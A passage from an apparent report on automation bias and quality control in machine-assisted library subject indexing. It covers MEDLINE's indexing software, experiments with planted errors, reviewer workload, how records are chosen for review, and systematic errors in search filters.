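The experiment is good evidence that suggestions changed the analysts' answers, but only weak evidence that they made those answers worse. The analysts may have agreed more with the model because it pointed out topics they would have missed, and no independent panel decided which topics were right.

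Akter and colleagues also compared how often the analysts assigned each of the 13 topics and found no statistically significant differences between the conditions. Their conclusion that the analysts were not relying too heavily on the model is too strong for two reasons. First, the test measured how common each topic was overall, so if suggestions led analysts to add "attendance" to one passage and drop it from another, the total would not change. Second, the experiment was so small that, for one topic, even a difference of 15 percentage points between working alone and working with suggestions would not have been statistically significant.

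Before this, the analysts had worked in pairs to draw up their own lists of topics from 11 other plans, a task more like looking for missing terms. The pair without suggestions listed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions listed eight, and the pair that also got a warning listed 11. The model's list had eight. The warned pair shared seven topics with the model, and the unwarned pair only three. With two people in each group, these differences could be due to the individuals, and a longer list is not always better. Still, the shorter lists are consistent with people searching less for topics the software didn't suggest.

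Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction. This suggests that reviewers will accept a wrong term more often when it needs replacing than when it only needs deleting. Deleting *Football* takes one click, but replacing *Neoplasms* with *Neoplasm Metastasis* means searching the vocabulary.

The primary care doctors who sent faulty AI-drafted replies unedited show that experts can miss errors in their own field. But every message came with a draft, so the test, like NLM's trial, does not show how often participants would have made the same mistakes unaided. That baseline matters because the emergency doctors who wrote notes by hand often left out the same items as a language model. If they had been reviewing the model's drafts, their omissions would have looked like automation bias.

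### A three-arm experiment for libraries

A library can measure automation bias by having its reviewers index documents in three ways:

| Arm | What the reviewer does | What the library saves |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | Indexes the document using the full text and the usual vocabulary tools | The finished list |
| Suggestions first | Sees the suggestions from the start, as in ordinary work | The suggestions and the finished list |
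| Suggestions after | Indexes the document, saves the list, then sees the suggestions and may revise it | The suggestions and both lists |

Each document goes to three reviewers, one in each arm. Every reviewer works in all three arms, but on different documents and in random order, so a good reviewer or a difficult document does not skew the comparison. All reviewers need the same text and similar deadlines. Since how much the suggestions help varies with experience at NLM, the library should include both new and experienced reviewers and report their results separately. It should also record how long each reviewer spends with the document before opening the suggestions.

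Before the experiment, the researchers plant a wrong term in the suggestions for some documents and leave a needed term out for others, but most documents keep their original suggestions. The results might look like this, using invented numbers and 200 documents of each kind:

| Result | No suggestions | Suggestions first | Suggestions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong term in the final record | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
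| Term left out of the suggestions but in the final record | 140 of 200 (70%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

The four unprompted wrong terms are there because a realistic planted error is one that some people would make anyway. The effect of seeing suggestions first is the difference between the first two columns:

Effect on wrong terms = 18% − 2% = 16 percentage points

Effect on missing terms = 70% − 55% = 15 percentage points

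These effects are almost the same size, but they account for very different shares of the errors. Without suggestions, reviewers would have assigned only four of the 36 wrong terms, so the suggestions account for about nine-tenths of them. Reviewers who saw suggestions first left out 45 percent of the needed terms, compared with 30 percent for people working alone, so the suggestions account for only a third of their omissions. Without the group working alone for comparison, researchers would have attributed all of those omissions to the software.

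The margin of error for a difference between two percentages depends on both of them. For the wrong terms, an approximate 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.06

The effect is therefore 16 points, give or take about 6. For missing terms it is 15 points, give or take about 9. The real margins could be wider if a few reviewers made most of the errors, so the analysis should account for which reviewer handled each document.

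In the third arm, the library can see some of the suggestions' influence directly. If a reviewer's first list lacks the planted term and the revised list has it, the suggestion almost certainly caused the change. With these numbers, one would expect about four reviewers to choose the wrong term on their own and about eight more to add it after seeing the suggestions. The library should also look for good terms that reviewers drop because the software did not suggest them.

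The first lists in this arm cannot replace the arm without suggestions, because someone who knows that help is coming may make less effort. If the first lists are noticeably worse than those from people who get no suggestions, expecting suggestions is affecting the work.

Automation bias can coexist with better records overall. Suppose that people working alone assign 70 percent of all needed terms, and that reviewers who see suggestions first assign 90 percent of the needed terms the software suggests and 55 percent of those it misses. With software that finds 72 percent of the needed terms, the recall NLM reports for its current program, the reviewers would assign:

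0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 55% ≈ 80%

That is ten points better than working alone, despite the bias. The gain disappears if the software finds fewer than about 43 percent of the needed terms. The calculation assumes that people working alone are as likely to think of the terms the software misses as the ones it finds, an assumption the experiment can check. It also leaves out the extra wrong terms, which the library would have to weigh against the gain.

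### Which remedies might help

Little direct evidence supports most of the usual remedies. A library can test any of them by adding a fourth arm in which reviewers see suggestions first, with the remedy in place.

Delaying the suggestions is the most promising option in theory, because reviewers must analyze the document before the software can influence them. Ruiz and Aronson found that most of NLM's regular users looked at the suggestions when they began indexing an article, though some did so at the end. Aronson and colleagues report that four of the ten indexers in the 2002 trial were willing to revise finished work, changing their indexing of five articles after a questionnaire made them look again at suggestions they had rejected. The trial did not establish whether the changes were improvements.

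The main objection to delaying suggestions is that reviews take longer, though suggestions may save less time than people expect. When Akter and colleagues timed their analysts on the first set of plans, those with suggestions took almost exactly as long as those without, a little over six minutes per plan. This estimate is very imprecise, so a library should time its own staff. A quicker version would have reviewers enter only the document's main subject before the list opens, which should protect the most important term but would do less for minor ones.

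Labeling suggestions as machine-made, as ZBW does, probably has little effect by itself. NLM's indexers knew where their suggestions came from, and most lacked confidence in them, but many still used them daily. The warning in Akter and colleagues' experiment was stronger than a label but barely reduced agreement with the model. Labels are still worth having because later users of the record can see which terms began as suggestions.

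Catalogers at the Library of Congress asked for confidence scores, which could help them decide which suggestions to check most carefully. The scores would have to be accurate, so that terms scored at 90 percent are right about nine times in ten. A wrong term with a high score may be harder to reject than one with no score. Scores also can't help catalogers notice a term missing from the list. The request is not evidence that scores make catalogers better at catching errors.

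Explanations have similar support. In the NLM survey, 70 percent of respondents considered it important to know where a suggested term came from, and 53 percent said they would probably use such a feature. The interviews suggest this is because some suggestions came from similar articles rather than the article itself, and indexers had to read more closely to find out whether they applied. Showing the sentence behind a suggestion, or stating that there isn't one, could make wrong terms easier to spot. But indexers also hoped that marked passages would let them scan the full text faster. If they read only those passages, they would be less likely to notice a subject that the software had missed.

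It is not clear that training reviewers would reduce automation bias. Less experienced indexers used NLM's suggestions more, which might suggest that expertise protects against the bias. But some experienced indexers avoided the bias by not looking at the suggestions, which does not show how they would respond if they had to review them. In Benk and Miller's experiment, greater knowledge of the task did not lead people to demand more evidence.

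Suggestions can also train indexers. Of NLM's 28 regular users, 19 said that using them had improved their skills. New indexers may learn the vocabulary faster this way, but they may also pick up the software's error patterns, such as terms that are too general. It would be sensible to have new staff index some documents without suggestions, then show them which planted errors they missed in others. None of the studies above tested whether this reduces automation bias.

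Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions could help or do harm, depending on which decisions they must explain. After each article in the 2002 trial, the National Library of Medicine asked indexers why they had rejected certain suggestions, but not why they had kept others. In routine work, asking only about rejections would make it easier to accept a term than to reject it, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people would then accept more errors. It would be fairer to ask reviewers to explain a small random sample of their decisions, including decisions to keep terms.

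Discussion between reviewers may also help. After comparing their lists, the six analysts in Akter and colleagues' study agreed on 13 topics, including five that the model had missed. They also dropped two of the model's topics as too broad. However, two of the analysts had worked without suggestions, and the five added topics may have come largely from them. If so, discussion would help less among reviewers who had all seen the same suggestions. A library trying this should have at least one person in each group first index the document without the model's suggestions.

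## Reviewer workload and the choice of records to review

Many ways of helping reviewers catch errors, such as having them index a document before they see the suggestions, take time. To judge whether it has enough staff time for them, a library needs to know how long its reviews take now and what reviewers do during them. Most libraries also have more records than their staff can check, so they have to decide which ones to leave unreviewed.

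### What to time

A full review has four parts. The reviewer reads enough of the document to know what it is about, checks each suggestion, looks for missing terms and repairs any faults. The time for one record is:

T = R + n·C + S + m·F

Here R is the reading time, n is the number of suggestions, C is the time to check one, S is the time spent looking for missing terms, m is the number of faults found, and F is the time to repair one. Suppose reading takes four minutes, the software suggests 13 terms that take ten seconds each to check, the search for missing terms takes two minutes, and the reviewer repairs two faults at a minute each. The review then takes about ten minutes.

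Someone indexing the same document without the software would also spend four minutes reading it. The software can save only part of the remaining time, and it adds the work of checking 13 suggestions. A library that reports a large saving should say which part of the work got shorter. Fewer repairs may mean the software has improved, but less reading or less searching for missing terms may mean reviewers are doing less of their job.

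The indexing program can log when a reviewer opens the document, searches the vocabulary and changes the record. These times give only a rough estimate of how long each of the four parts takes, because a reviewer may check suggestions against the document while reading it.

### Published times and costs

The best-known cost figure is an estimate by Mao and Lu, cited by Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, that manual indexing of a MEDLINE article cost about $10 and took two to three months. Most of that time must have been waiting, since $10 pays for only 15 minutes of an indexer's work at $40 an hour. MEDLINE added 1,279,327 indexed citations in 2023, 74 percent more than in 2013. At $10 each, indexing them all by hand would have cost about $12.8 million. The estimate doesn't include the cost of correcting a record that software has already indexed.

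Some impressive speed figures for machine indexing exclude the time a person would need to check the results. *Better Recommendations* reports that a program at the National Library of Estonia indexed a book in about a minute, 10 to 15 times faster than a cataloger. It also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT drafted headings for 30 theses in three minutes, for about 25 cents.

Stapleton et al., in *Computer-assisted Indexing Complements Manual Selection of Subject Terms for Metadata*, compared two ways of indexing 35 issues of a Florida cattle magazine. A program picked the most frequent vocabulary terms in the full text of each issue. Two researchers chose terms with a scoring sheet that gave extra points to topics that appeared on the cover or in the table of contents, or that were important to the state's cattle industry. Across the sample, the top five terms for each issue included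 36 different terms from the program and 125 from the researchers. The two methods produced the same term for the same issue only 24 times.

Readers of a cattle magazine need terms that distinguish one issue from another, although more variety is not always better. A reviewer who started from the program's list would therefore have had a lot to add. The team also had to prepare the program through four rounds of rule writing, in which it added more than 200 terms to the vocabulary, excluded 63 and modified 37 rules. Stapleton et al. conclude that the software speeds up indexing, but they chose not to measure time or effort, so the study does not show how much time it saved, if any.

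Early chatbots don't seem to have saved catalogers much time either. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, tested the free versions of three chatbots in May 2024 on 50 textbook exercises in assigning Library of Congress headings. ChatGPT gave at least one acceptable heading for 54 percent of the exercises, Gemini for 26 percent and Copilot for 10 percent. Dobreski and Hastings did not time anyone, but they doubted that such tools could save much cataloging time, because a cataloger would have to check that each heading exists, means what the chatbot claims and is specific enough. They also cite a 2023 survey of 26 universities in which many respondents felt that chatbots had not made them more productive. All of this concerns models now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about how much time a cataloger could save today.

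Better measurements come from biocurators, who read research papers and enter facts from them into databases. In *tagtog*, an expert took 6 hours and 34 minutes to mark maize genes in 20 documents by hand, and 4 hours and 5 minutes to correct the software's marks in 20 others. The second set may have been easier, and the expert had more practice by then. Of the two curators who reported their times in *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, one was a third faster with the software and the other took a fifth longer.

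Software can also improve the work without making it faster. In *The BEL information extraction workflow (BELIEF)*, five curators wrote statements about biology in a formal language. They completed an average of 5.0 documents with the software and 4.8 without it, and the most experienced curator completed more without it. But all 25 documents produced with the software were free of syntax errors, compared with 16 of the 24 produced without it.

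These studies date from 2009 to 2016 and involve very few people. The small numbers matter because curators work at very different speeds. *Text mining and manual curation of chemical-gene-disease networks* gave three curators the same 112 articles, and the slowest took almost three times as long per curated article as the fastest. A library should therefore compare each reviewer's times with and without suggestions, which the three-arm experiment makes possible.

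It should also count the setup work. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?*, an opinion piece by the head of a biological database, complains that reports of faster curation come without a full cost-benefit analysis from which to calculate the payback time. The basic calculation is simple:

Records needed to break even = setup time / time saved per record

If preparing the software takes 200 hours and each review is two minutes shorter, the library recovers the preparation time after 6,000 records. A collection of a few hundred magazine issues would be too small to reach that point.

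### When a shorter review means less checking

One of the largest time savings in biocuration came from having curators read less. In *Semi-automated curation of protein subcellular localization*, three curators recorded where in the cell various proteins occur. Going through 20 papers took them 82 to 102 minutes by hand and 6 to 10 minutes when they worked from sentences that a program had picked out. A curator who sees only those sentences cannot find a fact that the program overlooked. The time saved may justify this if the program overlooks very little, but the times don't measure how much it overlooks.

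The same thing can happen with subject headings if a reviewer reads the suggestions and the title but not the document. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* suggests that clinicians reading medical images rely too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appear at the start rather than after a first decision.

To find out whether reviewers are skipping checks, a library can measure times and catch rates together. Suppose each record contains one planted error. Reviewers who take ten minutes per record catch 60 percent of the errors, and after a change to the screen they take six minutes and catch 45 percent:

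| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed per hour | 6 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 45% |
| Errors caught per hour | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Errors left in every 100 reviewed records | 40 | 55 |

The reviewers check less carefully but catch more errors per hour. Faster review is better if the library has a long queue of equally faulty records that nobody would otherwise see. If the library already reviews every record, faster review just lets more errors through.

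Ordinary logs can also give some clues about whether reviewers are reading the documents. Reviewers who read them should take longer over long ones, so review times that hardly vary with length are a warning sign. Another is that reviewers start to catch a smaller share of missing terms but about the same share of wrong ones, since missing terms take more reading to find.

### Attention when errors are rare

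As software improves, reviewers have to go through more correct terms for each error they find. Experiments on visual search suggest that this could make them miss more of the errors that remain. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, that only some of the images contain. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

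*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a higher decision threshold in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) did not reliably change.

Reviewer A in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.9 and a threshold of 0.70, giving a catch rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If A's threshold rose to 1.2 because errors were rare, the catch rate would fall to about 40 percent and the false alarm rate to about 2 percent. A would still be able to distinguish errors from correct terms equally well, but would accept more doubtful terms.

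The effect may be smaller in everyday work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get this feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. But they found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so expertise may not protect reviewers much.

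Subject indexing might produce the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As examples of one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a bad heading might likewise start to reject headings that are merely unusual, which would raise the false alarm rate. Judging whether a heading fits a book is arguably closer to sorting than to spotting a weapon, and it takes minutes rather than seconds. Only a test with reviewers can show which effect is stronger.

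Wrong terms already seem to be rare in MEDLINE, but missing terms are more common. In a 2024 briefing, National Library of Medicine staff described a check in which indexers reviewed the differences between human indexing and that of MTIX, the current program, on 185 articles. The indexers judged only 12 percent of MTIX's extra terms to be wrong. The staff put this at 5 percent of all the terms it assigned, though their other figures imply nearer 3 percent. Almost two-thirds of the terms MTIX had left out were real omissions. A curator who checks only the listed terms will therefore find an error in at most about one in 20, and will miss the more common problem of omitted terms.

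Planting errors may help reviewers stay alert, in addition to measuring how many they catch. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the ordinary images. The researchers added 50 images to every 250 ordinary ones and showed the students the right answer after each added image. For some students all the added images contained a T, and for others half did. Both groups then missed fewer of the Ts in the ordinary images, without raising more false alarms.

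Airports already do something similar by projecting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Further experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the added targets help by making targets seem more common, but only help people find targets that resemble the added ones. A library that planted absurd terms might therefore make its reviewers better at finding absurd terms but no better at finding omissions. Planted errors also take up reviewing time, since one record in every six would be a test at the rate used in this experiment.

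Other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each record may therefore do little for a library. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention. If this is also true of reviewers, shorter sessions and more varied work could help.

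### The objection to proofreading

Some catalogers object to reviewing machine suggestions at all. The essay *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop* argues that deciding what a book is about is the intellectual part of cataloging, and that nobody wants to be "a proofreader for a bot". It says there is little comfort in assurances that people will still be needed to check the machine, since a library needs few people for that and the rest could lose their jobs. It also objects to AI's energy use and concludes that libraries do not need to do any of this.

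The main reply is that many works would otherwise have no subject terms. *Better Recommendations* points out that readers can't find books waiting in a cataloging backlog, even though the library has paid for them. Kasprzik reports that ZBW's software added terms to more than 100,000 records in its first six months of direct access to the database, nearly seven times as many as the library's experts index in that time.

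This is a good answer to the claim that there is no need for automation, though a library could also hire more people. At $10 an article, clearing NLM's former backlog of more than 850,000 articles by hand would have cost about $8.5 million. This answer leaves open whether the remaining jobs are worth having, and the evidence on rare errors gives some practical reason to take that complaint seriously. If proofreading is so monotonous that people's minds wander, it will be bad for the records as well as the staff.

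The researchers who tested ChatGPT on theses thought correcting draft headings was less daunting than creating them from scratch. A library could have its catalogers index some documents without software suggestions, particularly the kinds that software handles badly. This would vary their work and provide examples of indexing that software has not influenced.

### Choosing records by importance

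Anyone who has more machine output than people can read, whether catalog records or AI-written code, has to choose what to check. The benefit of reviewing a record depends on four things:

Expected benefit per minute = (chance of a fault × harm if it stays × catch rate) / minutes per review

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) gives a lot of weight to harm when it chooses which records to review. When it introduced MTIX, NLM said it would curate about one-third of articles, focusing on genes and proteins and on publication types such as systematic reviews and clinical trials, because many people search for these. In the briefing, staff said that curators look at every record of the most important publication types.

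MTIX is better at publication types than at most other terms, with an F1 score of 88 percent compared with 74 percent overall. Checking publication types can still make sense if faults in them do more harm. For example, if 5 percent of clinical trial records have a fault and each fault does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, reviewing one of these records is worth more than reviewing an ordinary record with a 30 percent chance of a fault (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 0.30 × 1 = 0.3).

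One-third of the 2023 volume is about 426,000 articles. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 35,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people. The 2026 change log may mean that curators now review a smaller share, which would reduce the work.

When records are selected for review by topic, an article on a subject that few people search for might never reach a curator, no matter how bad its terms are.

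### Choosing records by the software's confidence

Libraries can also use the software's scores to find records that are likely to be faulty. ZBW first applies a minimum confidence score to each term, which removes many wrong terms but can leave a record incomplete. Suppose the software suggests one term with a score of 0.95 and four with scores of 0.40. With a minimum of 0.50, only the first term remains. It is probably right, but the document may well need others.

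To deal with this, ZBW uses a program called qualle, which estimates the quality of the whole record. Its design comes from *Content-Based Quality Estimation for Automatic Subject Indexing of Short Texts* and works as follows:

1. The indexing software reads a short text, such as a title, and suggests terms, each with a confidence score.
2. A second model, trained on records that people indexed, estimates how many terms the document should have. It can do this separately for each main category of the vocabulary, such as place names.
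3. The program compares these numbers with the suggestions. If a title mentions "three European countries", it expects about three place names, although it can't know which ones. A list with none is probably incomplete.
4. The program looks for other warning signs, including a very short title, low confidence scores and words that were absent from its training examples. "Brexit" would have been such a word when it was new.
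5. A final model combines all these clues into an estimate of the record's recall.
6. The library sets a minimum for this estimate and holds back the records that fall below it.

In a test on about 400,000 economics publications, the correlation between estimated and actual recall was 0.65, so the estimate accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in recall. Comparing the expected number of terms with the number suggested helped the estimate most. When the researchers kept only records with an estimated recall of at least 30 percent, average recall was 44 percent higher than for the full collection and precision did not fall, but the remaining records got no machine indexing.

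Kasprzik explains that qualle replaced a cruder rule in 2022, after ZBW's experts had reviewed its output. The old rule accepted a record only if it had at least two terms from one of the vocabulary's two core economics sections, so it could reject good indexing of a publication on a neighboring subject.

ZBW uses qualle to estimate which machine-indexed records are good enough to enter its database. Another library could send the records with the lowest quality estimates to reviewers. A program like this might well flag the "Tackling Metastasis" editorial, because a two-word title contains little information. But a longer title full of familiar words can lead the indexing software to suggest the wrong headings while the quality estimate stays high.

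### Checks that need no reviewer

A computer can check some things on every record, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. *Better Recommendations* describes tools in which a language model proposes headings and a program looks each one up in the Library of Congress's online authority service. The service returns the official form of the heading, if there is one, along with similar headings. The model then revises its list, and the cataloger sees the result with links to the official entries. Librarians who tried the tools responded enthusiastically, but the article doesn't measure how much the check improves accuracy or saves time.

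The results from Dobreski and Hastings show how many errors such a check could find. They classified the wrong headings from each chatbot:

| Chatbot (May 2024) | Wrong headings | Heading does not exist | Share a lookup would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Copilot | 45 | 26 | 58% |
| Gemini | 33 | 19 | 58% |

The lookup would have helped least with ChatGPT, the best of the three, because most of its errors were real headings that were too broad, too narrow or missing a necessary subdivision, such as *Butterflies* for a book on the naming of butterflies. A reviewer has to know what the book is about to find those errors. The check is still worth running on every record because it takes almost no effort.

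### Dividing reviewers' time

Suppose a library has 10,000 machine-indexed records, of which 800 are faulty. Its reviewers have time for 1,000 records and catch 60 percent of the faulty ones they see. If the library picks records at random, about 80 of the 1,000 will be faulty, and the reviewers will catch 48:

1,000 × 0.08 × 0.60 = 48

Now suppose that it sends them the 1,000 records with the lowest confidence, and that 30 percent of those are faulty:

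1,000 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 180

Reviewers catch almost four times as many errors when they review low-confidence records. This would be the better choice even if those records took three times as long to review, since reviewers would still catch 60 errors. Errors are also more common in this queue, which may help reviewers stay alert.

But 620 faulty records remain. Reviewers saw 120 of these and missed the fault. The other 500 are among the 9,000 records that nobody reviewed because the software was more confident about them. If the library always chooses records for review this way, it will never find out how many of the unreviewed ones are faulty. It might conclude from the 180 corrections that it has the problem under control.

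A mixed rule avoids this. The library could give 800 reviews to the records with the lowest confidence and 200 to a random sample of the rest. If 30 percent of the 800 are faulty, the results are:

| Selection | Faulty records seen | Caught | Left in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 80 | 48 | 752 |
| 1,000 with the lowest confidence | 300 | 180 | 620 |
| 800 with the lowest confidence, 200 at random from the rest | about 252 | about 151 | about 649 |

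Using the random sample means catching about 29 fewer errors, but it lets the library estimate how many faults there are in the records it would otherwise ignore. About 12 of the 200 sampled records should be faulty, or 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Combining the samples from five batches of similar records reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. The samples can also help the library notice changes over time.

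A library that, like NLM, gives priority to important records can divide the 800 reviews between those and the low-confidence ones. A new program might reasonably use half of all reviews for random records until the library has tested whether low confidence predicts faults. After that, one-fifth, as in this example, is a reasonable starting point, though no study has established the best share.

Reviewers should get all the records in one queue, without knowing why the library chose each one. If they knew that a record came from the confident group, they might check it less carefully. The random records also need a second check by someone with the full text. A first reviewer who catches 60 percent of faulty records would find only about seven of the 12, and the library would underestimate the error rate by two-fifths.

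## Finding systematic errors that review of single records misses

A random sample shows a library what share of its records are faulty, but two libraries with the same share can have very different problems. Errors may be scattered, with every record about equally likely to have one, or correlated, with one cause producing the same error in many similar records.

Suppose 10,000 records describe trials in people, and 100 of them lack the term *Humans*. If the 100 are scattered, someone who searches with that term for 20 relevant trials will miss one in about every fifth search. If instead all 100 are among 500 diet trials, because words like "beef" or "milk" led the software to index them as animal studies, someone looking for 20 diet trials will miss about four. Searches on other topics will miss none, and the overall error rate will still be 1 percent.

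Human indexers can also share mistakes, since they have the same training and rules. But a single program indexes all of MEDLINE, so any consistent mistake it makes affects every record that triggers it.

### Apples and apple trees

In June 2024, Wilson retrieved every MEDLINE record that software had indexed with *Malus*, the MeSH term for apple trees, without human review. Wilson screened the titles and abstracts of all 1,705 records, then checked the full text of 178 that looked wrong or doubtful. In 135 records (7.9 percent), the article was not about the fruit or the tree.

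| Why "apple" appeared | Wrong records |
|---|---|
| Metaphors, similes and idioms, such as "bad apples" | 80 |
| Names and terms, such as Apple, Inc., thorn apples and a technique for filming cataract surgery | 50 |
| Acronyms, such as a study called APPLES | 4 |
| A passing reference to Isaac Newton | 1 |

Anyone who read one of these articles would see that *Malus* was wrong, but few reviewers would come across one. Only 22 of the wrong records were for articles published in 2023, when MEDLINE added about 1.28 million indexed citations. A reviewer who checked 5,000 random records a year would see such an error about once every 12 years, and would probably take it for an isolated mistake.

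The scoping review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* wrongly attributes these errors to MTIX, NLM's current program. MTIX had indexed only 82 of the 1,705 records, all of them correctly. At the older software's error rate, six or seven of the 82 would have been wrong, so the improvement is probably real, but a program that was wrong 4 percent of the time could also get all 82 right by chance.

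Checks of other terms have found higher error rates. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* reports that 26.8 percent of articles indexed with *Overdiagnosis* were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or false positive tests. *Papilledema*, a swelling of the optic nerve, was wrong in 41 percent of the case reports examined, and *Adaptive Clinical Trial* in 46.7 percent of articles. Human indexers wrongly labeled only about 5 percent of articles as randomized trials. Researchers probably chose to check terms they already suspected, so these figures don't show how often terms are wrong in general. The errors also aren't all due to the software, since checks of very specific terms have found high error rates in human indexing too.

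### Terms for sex and age

Some correlated errors don't look like errors when a reviewer sees only one record. NLM uses a small set of terms called check tags, such as *Humans*, *Female* and *Aged*, to describe who or what a study examined. If a record lacks *Female*, a reviewer might reasonably assume that the study included no women or that the article didn't say.

Suppose the software omits *Male* from 5 percent of the records that need it and *Female* from 15 percent. A reviewer would have to tally about 70 studies of both sexes to be reasonably confident that the rates differ. If the rates were 5 and 7 percent, the reviewer would need about 1,100. Overall accuracy would not reveal the gap between 5 and 15 percent, because the software would make as many errors if it omitted each term from 10 percent of these records.

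Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, looked for patterns of this kind. They ran the titles and abstracts of 20 articles from 2000 through a 2011 public version of NLM's software. They chose articles from 2000 because NLM's indexers did not yet see machine suggestions then. Ten articles came from journals with high citation rates and ten from journals with low ones.

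Human indexers had assigned both *Male* and *Female* to six of the articles. The software ranked *Male* higher in all six, by an average of 25.5 places, although in three the gap was only three places. Chen and colleagues see this as gender bias. But the software's final list for each of these articles included both terms or neither, so the ranking never led it to suggest *Male* without *Female*. The clearest mistake was assigning *Male* as well as *Female* to an article about a questionnaire for detecting abuse of women.

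The software also left out *Aged*, which covers ages 65 to 79, for four articles where indexers had used it. None of the four abstracts mentioned age, so only someone with the full text could have known that the term applied.

Twenty articles are too few to establish a rate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and NLM has since replaced the software. Later evidence suggests that the main problem was missing terms for both sexes. In *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) report that the use of *Male*, *Female* and major age terms fell sharply while NLM used MTIA, the program before MTIX. They also cite Philippopoulos's finding that no record indexed by MTIA had the term for intersex persons, though about 100 should have had it. An indexer might overlook that term in one article, but its absence from about 100 points to a fault in the system.

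In a briefing, the National Library of Medicine (2024) said that MTIX did worst on the check tags for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over. Abstracts often give too little information to separate these groups from neighboring age groups.

### Human studies that search filters discard

Researchers who want all the evidence on a treatment often use a search filter to remove animal studies. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends a common filter that discards every record that has a term for animals but lacks *Humans*. If the software assigns *Mice* but not *Humans* to a trial in people, the filter removes the trial before anyone reads its title.

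In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) measured how often this happened. They ran Cochrane's search for randomized trials on MEDLINE records from 2021 and 2022, kept only the records that the filter discarded, and grouped them by indexing method. Two people screened each record for studies of humans, defined broadly to include laboratory work on human cells. The team later repeated the procedure on records that MTIX indexed between May and December 2024.

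| Indexing method | Records discarded by the filter | Human studies among them | Randomized trials in a clinical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA, no human review | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| Curated (software, then human review) | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| Human indexing | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| MTIX, no human review | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) | Not reported |

Wrongly discarded clinical trials were nearly seven times as common among records indexed by MTIA as among those indexed by people. The likely causes also differed. The abstracts of 32 of MTIA's 205 misindexed studies mentioned earlier work on animals, though the new studies were not animal studies. None of the 56 errors by human indexers had this cause. Another 39 of MTIA's errors involved animal products such as meat or milk, and 17 of those were in studies of diets. Five involved phrases such as "click a mouse".

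These percentages are shares of the records that the filter discarded, not of all search results. Askin and colleagues warn that the filter could remove one human trial for every 100 machine-indexed records in a search. This estimate is too high because a search also returns many records that the filter keeps.

The low rate among curated records is encouraging for human review, since curators may well have added *Humans* where the software had left it out. Fourteen of the records changed from "Automated" to "Curated" after the team's search, often with a human term added. But NLM does not choose records for curation at random, so the curated records may have been easier to begin with.

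MTIX did better than the human indexers had, although the comparison covers different years. Its most common error, which human indexers also made, was to use only animal terms for an article that reported both an animal study and a human one. The mistakes peculiar to MTIA seem to have largely disappeared.

Embase, another large medical database, has the same problem as MEDLINE. *Removing records on animals and nonhumans in Ovid Embase* compares 11 filters and reports that every one removed some records with human participants. It suggests that records with only automated indexing may be at greater risk of removal.

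### Searchers as a second check

A curator looks at one record with a dozen or so terms, but a search brings together many records that share a term. Someone who searches for *Emblems and Insignia* and finds a page of articles about warning signs of disease will notice at once that something is wrong, and may guess that the software misread "red flags".

Garlock and Amar-Zifkin describe two corrections that NLM made after feedback from librarians. The phrase "red flags" no longer automatically produces *Emblems and Insignia*, and "sex assigned at birth" no longer produces *Infant*. The second error could have put studies of adults into searches for research on babies. A searcher's report can prevent the same error in every future record that contains the phrase, whereas a curator's correction fixes only one record.

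Librarians have also posted examples of indexing errors on social media, some under the hashtag #meshfail. A 2023 post showed that the software had indexed Quaker parrots as Protestants. NLM staff used the same example in 2024 to explain what MTIX would get right.

However, outside checks can be slow. Askin and colleagues ran their first search in March 2023 and published the results in January 2025, nine months after NLM replaced MTIA. Their findings could still warn searchers about old records, but they came too late to improve MTIA.

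### Repair by rule or by retraining

MTIA's handwritten rules came mostly from indexers' feedback over many years. A library with a system like this can correct the "red flags" error with a rule that ignores the phrase when assigning *Emblems and Insignia*. Such a rule is quick to write, and anyone can see what it does.

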